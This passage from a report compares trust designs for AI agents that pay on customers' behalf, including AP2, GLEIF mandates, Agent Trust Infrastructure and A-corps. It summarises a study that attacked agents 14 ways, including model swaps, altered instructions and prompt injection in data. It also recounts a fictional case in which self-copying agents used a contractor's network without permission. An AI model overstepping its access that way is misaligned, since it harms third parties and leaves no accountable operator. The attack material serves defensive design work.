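| Card network's part | Lists the agent's key and supplies the token | Can check the payment mandate and supply the token | Can check the payment mandate and supply the token |

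The choice matters most if someone steals the AI provider's key. With a User Credential, the thief would still need the customer's phone to create a new spending limit, but with a Trusted Agent Provider, the thief could forge limits for every customer whose wallet trusts that provider.

The provider's signature is more convenient, because the customer doesn't need a credential beforehand. But every wallet and shop then has to decide which AI providers to trust, and few of them might trust a small provider. A User Credential works with many agents, so the customer could change AI providers without asking her bank for a new credential.

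### Identifiers for companies

A business needs to prove that whoever sent an agent had the right to spend its money. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that banks use to identify organisations, could be a starting point. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system and has developed a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper published in September, proposes adding "Agent Mandate Credentials". For a bakery that buys flour, the chain might work like this:

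1. GLEIF authorises an issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the bakery exists and gives it a verifiable LEI.
3. The bakery gives its finance manager a credential for that role.
4. The manager gives an agent a mandate to spend up to €2,000 a month on flour.
5. The bakery's bank checks each signature back to GLEIF.

If the manager left, the bakery could withdraw the role credential, which would give the bank a reason to reject the agent's mandate. The AI provider couldn't create a valid mandate by itself because the chain starts with the bakery's legal identity.

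GLEIF expects organisations to use groups of short-lived agents and to change the agents' permissions often. This could overwhelm a system that needs an outside issuer at each step. The bakery could avoid delays by issuing mandates to its own agents, but the bank would then have to check for revocations by both the bakery and the issuer.

The working paper describes pilot concepts and reports no test results. Its approach would do little for the customer who wants headphones, because LEIs are for organisations and people in business. For supplier payments, though, it would show whether the person giving the instruction had the authority to give it, which an AI provider usually can't confirm.

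### Certificates from each organisation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that every organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents. Nobody stands above these authorities. If a start-up's agent contacts a bank, the bank makes three checks before acting on the request:

- **Identity:** the agent must sign the request with its own key.
- **Trust:** the start-up's authority must have certified that key, and the certificate must be in date and not revoked. An authority may vouch only for its own organisation.
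- **Attestation:** the agent must be running the model, tools and standing instructions that the start-up approved.

The bank then also checks each thing the request makes its systems do, such as reading a database. Nguyen and Husain built a simulation with eight organisations and ran the security tests between two of them. They tried 14 kinds of attack on agents using five different models, and a panel of AI models judged the outcomes. The table gives some of the results:

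| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check was added | Stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a request without credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Using a certificate from an unknown authority | 56% | 100% |
| Attacking through a compromised partner | 37% | 93% |
| Vouching for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Swapping in a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Changing the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |

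All the defences together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The models refused the initial 43% on their own, though refusal rates varied considerably between models. The checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

These are good results, especially for model swaps, which a signature and certificate alone can't detect. The rule against vouching for other organisations would also have kept the intruder at DigiNotar from impersonating Google. But the attestation check isn't designed to catch instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, and 16% of all attacks still succeeded.

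The bank also has to trust the start-up's report of what its agent is running. In the simulation, the checks compared values inside the same program, so the experiment didn't test whether a dishonest organisation could submit a false report. Nguyen and Husain tested revocation only by cutting off a whole partner, which would stop the start-up's honest agents along with the compromised one.

Doing without a central authority creates work too. If eight organisations each had to decide whether to trust the other seven, they would make 56 decisions, and a thousand organisations would make 999,000. They could appoint a committee to keep one list of members, but that committee would have much the same power as a browser's root programme. The design therefore suits companies that already have contracts with each other better than it suits a shop open to everyone.

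### A company run by AI agents

It can be hard to tell who is responsible when many agents work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional customer who accepts an agent's offer to speed up her home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because some of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then several of them no longer exist, and no one admits to running the one that approved the connection.

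Arbel and colleagues want the law to create the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and people own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate that leads back to the A-corp and its owners, and the law would not treat an action without one as the A-corp's. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on narrower permissions to other agents. The plan includes a registry, and Arbel and colleagues think legal requirements will be necessary because too few people would join voluntarily.

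In the headphones example, a shop could look up the agent's A-corp and know whom to sue. The A-corp could also pay for mistakes with its own money, an advantage over schemes that only identify the agent. But an A-corp with $50 in its account couldn't refund $139. Its owners might have to pay if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, though the customer would have to prove that they could have. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would help, as it does in European open banking.

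Arbel and colleagues also hope that A-corps will make AI agents themselves respond to the law. They argue that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it will try to avoid fines and will share control only with agents that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that share control with the wrong agents to run out of money.

This argument depends on agents having goals stable enough for a fine to influence them. That may become true of an agent that runs a business for years, but it is doubtful for one that buys a single pair of headphones and then stops. In that case, holding the customer or operator directly responsible would be simpler. No one has tested the proposal, and it would give AI agents control over property before anyone knows how to make them reliable. The paper discusses that danger as an objection to its own plan.

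### Credentials that customers keep themselves

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder creates and controls with a private key, without needing a company to assign it. An agent can have one too. The identifier alone shows only that the same key-holder has returned, so holders also collect signed credentials from organisations that know something about them. For example, a person's bank might confirm that she has an account, and a passport office might confirm her date of birth.

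She can keep these credentials on her phone and show only part of one. If a shop needs her date of birth but not her address, the process could work like this:

1. The passport office adds a different long random number to each fact and calculates a fingerprint of each pair.
2. It signs the list of fingerprints and gives her the list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. Her phone sends the shop the signed list, her date of birth and the random number for that fact.
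4. The shop recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list. It can't work out her address from the remaining fingerprints.

Without the random numbers, the shop could guess the hidden facts. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer could try them all in an instant.

AP2 uses this method to show each company only the parts of a mandate it needs. The shop sees which goods she approved, while the wallet and card network see the payment limits. A fingerprint links the two mandates so they can be combined in a dispute.

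User-held credentials would particularly help a customer who runs open-source software on her own laptop. She has no AI provider to vouch for her, but her bank could confirm who she is, and her phone could sign the agent's spending limit. A shop might still refuse an unfamiliar agent, because AP2 lets shops decide which agents to accept.

Identifiers created by agents offer much less protection. A shop could ban an agent that cheated it, but the agent's operator could create a new identifier within seconds. To make a ban effective, the shop would need a credential linking the agent to a person or company that can't replace its identity so easily.

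### Comparing the designs

The tables apply the same questions to each design, starting with whom a bank or shop has to trust:

| Design | Trust anchor | How many are there? | Can a customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network's directory | The network | A few | Yes, by using another network's card |
| AP2 with a Trusted Agent Provider | The AI provider | As many as wallets and shops accept | Only by changing agents |
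| Agent Mandate Credentials | GLEIF, through its issuers | One at the top, with several issuers | A company can change issuers but not replace GLEIF |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The organisation running the agent | One for each organisation | Only by using another organisation's agent |
| A-corps | A state-backed registry | Probably one for each country or state | Possibly, by registering elsewhere |
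| User-held credentials, including AP2's User Credential | The issuer, such as a bank | Potentially many | Yes, if shops accept another issuer |

Speed, liability and privacy depend on how each design works in practice, and the proposals leave some of this open:

| Design | How fast is revocation? | Who pays for errors? | What does the anchor learn about the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network's directory | The network can refuse the next payment | Usual card rules, but unclear if the agent erred | Where, when and how much she spends |
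| AP2 with a Trusted Agent Provider | The wallet can refuse the next payment. Otherwise the mandate lasts until it expires | AP2 leaves this to others | Her instructions and what the agent buys |
| Agent Mandate Credentials | Depends on how often banks check | Existing law and contracts | Company details, and perhaps its agents' permissions |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | At the next request, once the bank has been told | Not covered | What its own agents do |
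| A-corps | Depends on the registry | The A-corp, and sometimes its owners | Who owns each A-corp |
| User-held credentials, including AP2's User Credential | At the next check of the issuer's list | Not covered by the credential | Little, unless it also handles the payment |

Card networks have an advantage in revocation. A shop may keep a copy of an agent's public key after Visa removes the key from the directory, but the payment still has to pass through Visa's network, so Visa can refuse the token without waiting for thousands of shops to update their records.

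Card networks do less well on privacy, although they already see most of this information when a customer uses her card without an agent. Visa's plan to attach more data to its tokens could let it learn more about customers. The AI provider that runs the agent will see the purchase whichever design a bank chooses.

### Do decentralised schemes still need trusted issuers?

Critics can object that decentralised schemes only shift trust from AI providers to credential issuers. Anyone can create an identifier, so a bank will still ask who checked the person behind it. It might then accept credentials only from a few large issuers, and a break-in at one of them could harm as many people as a break-in at an AI provider.

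This is correct, but the schemes are still useful. A bank can rely on different issuers for different facts, so a thief who broke into the passport office's system couldn't forge a customer's spending limit. The customer can keep a spare credential from a second issuer in case the first fails. The issuer doesn't have to take part each time she uses a credential, so it can't watch everything she does.

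Sometimes the bank doesn't need an outside issuer, because it already knows its customers. It could register a key on a customer's phone when she logs in, and would then be relying on its own identity check. AP2's documentation mentions keys like this as a possible later option.

Phone makers pose a more serious problem. The customer would probably keep her credentials in a wallet from Apple or Google, and Google also runs agents. AP2 lets one company play every role in a purchase, so Google could supply the agent, the screen where the customer approves the limit, and the wallet that enforces it. The signatures would all be valid, but there would be little independent checking.

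### Using AI providers as one source among several

With user-held credentials, including AP2's User Credential, AI providers would have a useful but limited role. In the headphones purchase, the bank would identify the customer, her phone would sign the $150 limit and her wallet would enforce it. The AI provider would identify its agent and log the instruction.

European open banking already keeps the customer's approval outside the AI provider's control. Agent Mandate Credentials could do the same for businesses, because each business would grant its agent's authority itself.

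The Visa–OpenAI partnership only partly reduces reliance on OpenAI. OpenAI can't override Visa's limits, but it may have the only full record of what the customer asked for. AP2 with a Trusted Agent Provider would depend on the AI company even more. Agent Trust Infrastructure and A-corps could separate the agent's operator from the company that made its model, but if OpenAI filled both roles, a bank would still rely mainly on OpenAI.

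Banks could prevent this by requiring someone other than the agent's operator to confirm the customer's approval. A bank could reasonably skip this step for a $5 purchase, where it would be a nuisance. When someone first claims a benefit, there is no account to link and card networks can't help. The benefits office could instead identify her from a digital identity document on her phone, without asking her AI provider.
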